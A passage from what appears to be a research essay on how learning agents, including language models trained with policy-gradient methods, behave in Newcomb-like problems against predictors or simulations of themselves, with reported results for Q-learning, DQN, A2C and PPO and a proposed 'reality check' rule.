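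In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2R − 1) + (1 − R), where R is the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 10(2R − 1) > 1, or R > 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent one-boxed when R was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below.

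The program had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and Aryal and colleagues say that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The result shows that a search over policies finds the best one when the environment is known. An ordinary program that calculated each policy's expected payoff would find the same policy, because with one known environment there is no worse case to guard against. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach works in both versions of *Death in Damascus*. In the experiment where their agent does learn, the rewards depend only on the action and a hidden state of the world, so it doesn't test learning against a predictor.

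A learner without a description of the environment could still search over policies by running each one for many trials and comparing their average earnings. Under fresh-seed simulation, it would find that p = 0.9 earns $900,100 and p = 0.5 earns $500,500, so it would learn to one-box (derivation). This method has to test policies one at a time, which is practical with a single p but not with all the parameters of a large network.

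### Environments that simulate the learner

Alexander and colleagues tested standard learning algorithms in their environments, including the tempting-button environment described earlier, where always pushing the button averages −0.5 per turn and never pushing it averages +0.5. The table gives the average reward per turn in that environment over 100,000 steps, then the average score over all 25 environments and the versions of them with every reward reversed. DQN, A2C and PPO are widely used algorithms for training neural networks.

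| Learner | Tempting button | Average score | Average score with "reality check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | −0.467 | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | −0.498 | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | −0.242 | 0.070 | 0.333 |

All four learned to push most of the time. The average rewards imply that PPO pushed about 74% of the time and A2C pushed almost always (derivation). This is the same failure as two-boxing under fresh-seed simulation. When the button is present, pushing is clearly better, and on the other turns the reward doesn't depend on the learner's action. Crediting the copy's push would reverse the gradient, because the copy faces the button three times as often as the learner does (derivation).

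The learner still fails here, even though the copies share its random draws. A shared seed solves Newcomb's problem because the copy and the learner face the same choice, so the action and the forecast always match. On a turn without a button, the copy and the learner face different situations, so the learner's action is no evidence of what the copy did.

Alexander and colleagues propose a change to the learner called the "reality check". Before it acts, the learner checks that it would have taken every action in its recorded history. If not, it repeats a single fixed action from then on. This never happens in real play, but the rule makes copies in impossible situations more predictable. It raised the average score of all four algorithms, though Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that one could design environments in which it hurts.

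A purely random learner scores exactly zero in these tests, with or without the check. In a two-action environment that rewards taking the same action as its copy, it would always match and earn +1 every turn if both used a shared pool of random numbers. With fresh draws, it would match half the time and average 0 (derivation). The reversed environments cancel its earnings in both cases, so the final score can't be used to tell which rule the simulation followed.

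### Language models

No published experiment appears to have trained the same learner under all three rules, or to have trained a language model against a predictor of itself. The nearest recent work on language models is *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reports that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to questions about Newcomb-like problems. A second model's similar answers are some evidence about what the first will do, but the second model isn't a predictor that responds to the first model's policy during training.

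The derivations for policy gradients should also apply to language models, which developers often train with similar methods. One common method samples several answers to the same prompt and rates each against the group's average. Suppose the developer runs one fresh-seed simulation per group and uses it to fill the box for every answer in the group. Because all the answers share one box, subtracting the average removes the million and leaves the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing, without the noise that would otherwise hide it. If the method also divides by the standard deviation within the group, as some versions do, the size of the $1,000 no longer matters, and the model may quickly learn to two-box (derivation).

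If each answer has its own box and the predictor reuses that answer's random draws, the one-boxing answers in the group get $1,000,000 and the others get $1,000, so the same method trains the agent to one-box. A developer who wants to keep the fresh-seed simulation can also credit the tokens of the simulated answer. The simulated answer must be rated against the simulated answers of other groups, because its own group's average already includes its effect. The real and simulated answers must also be on the same dollar scale, or the $1,000 could outweigh the $1,000,000 (derivation).
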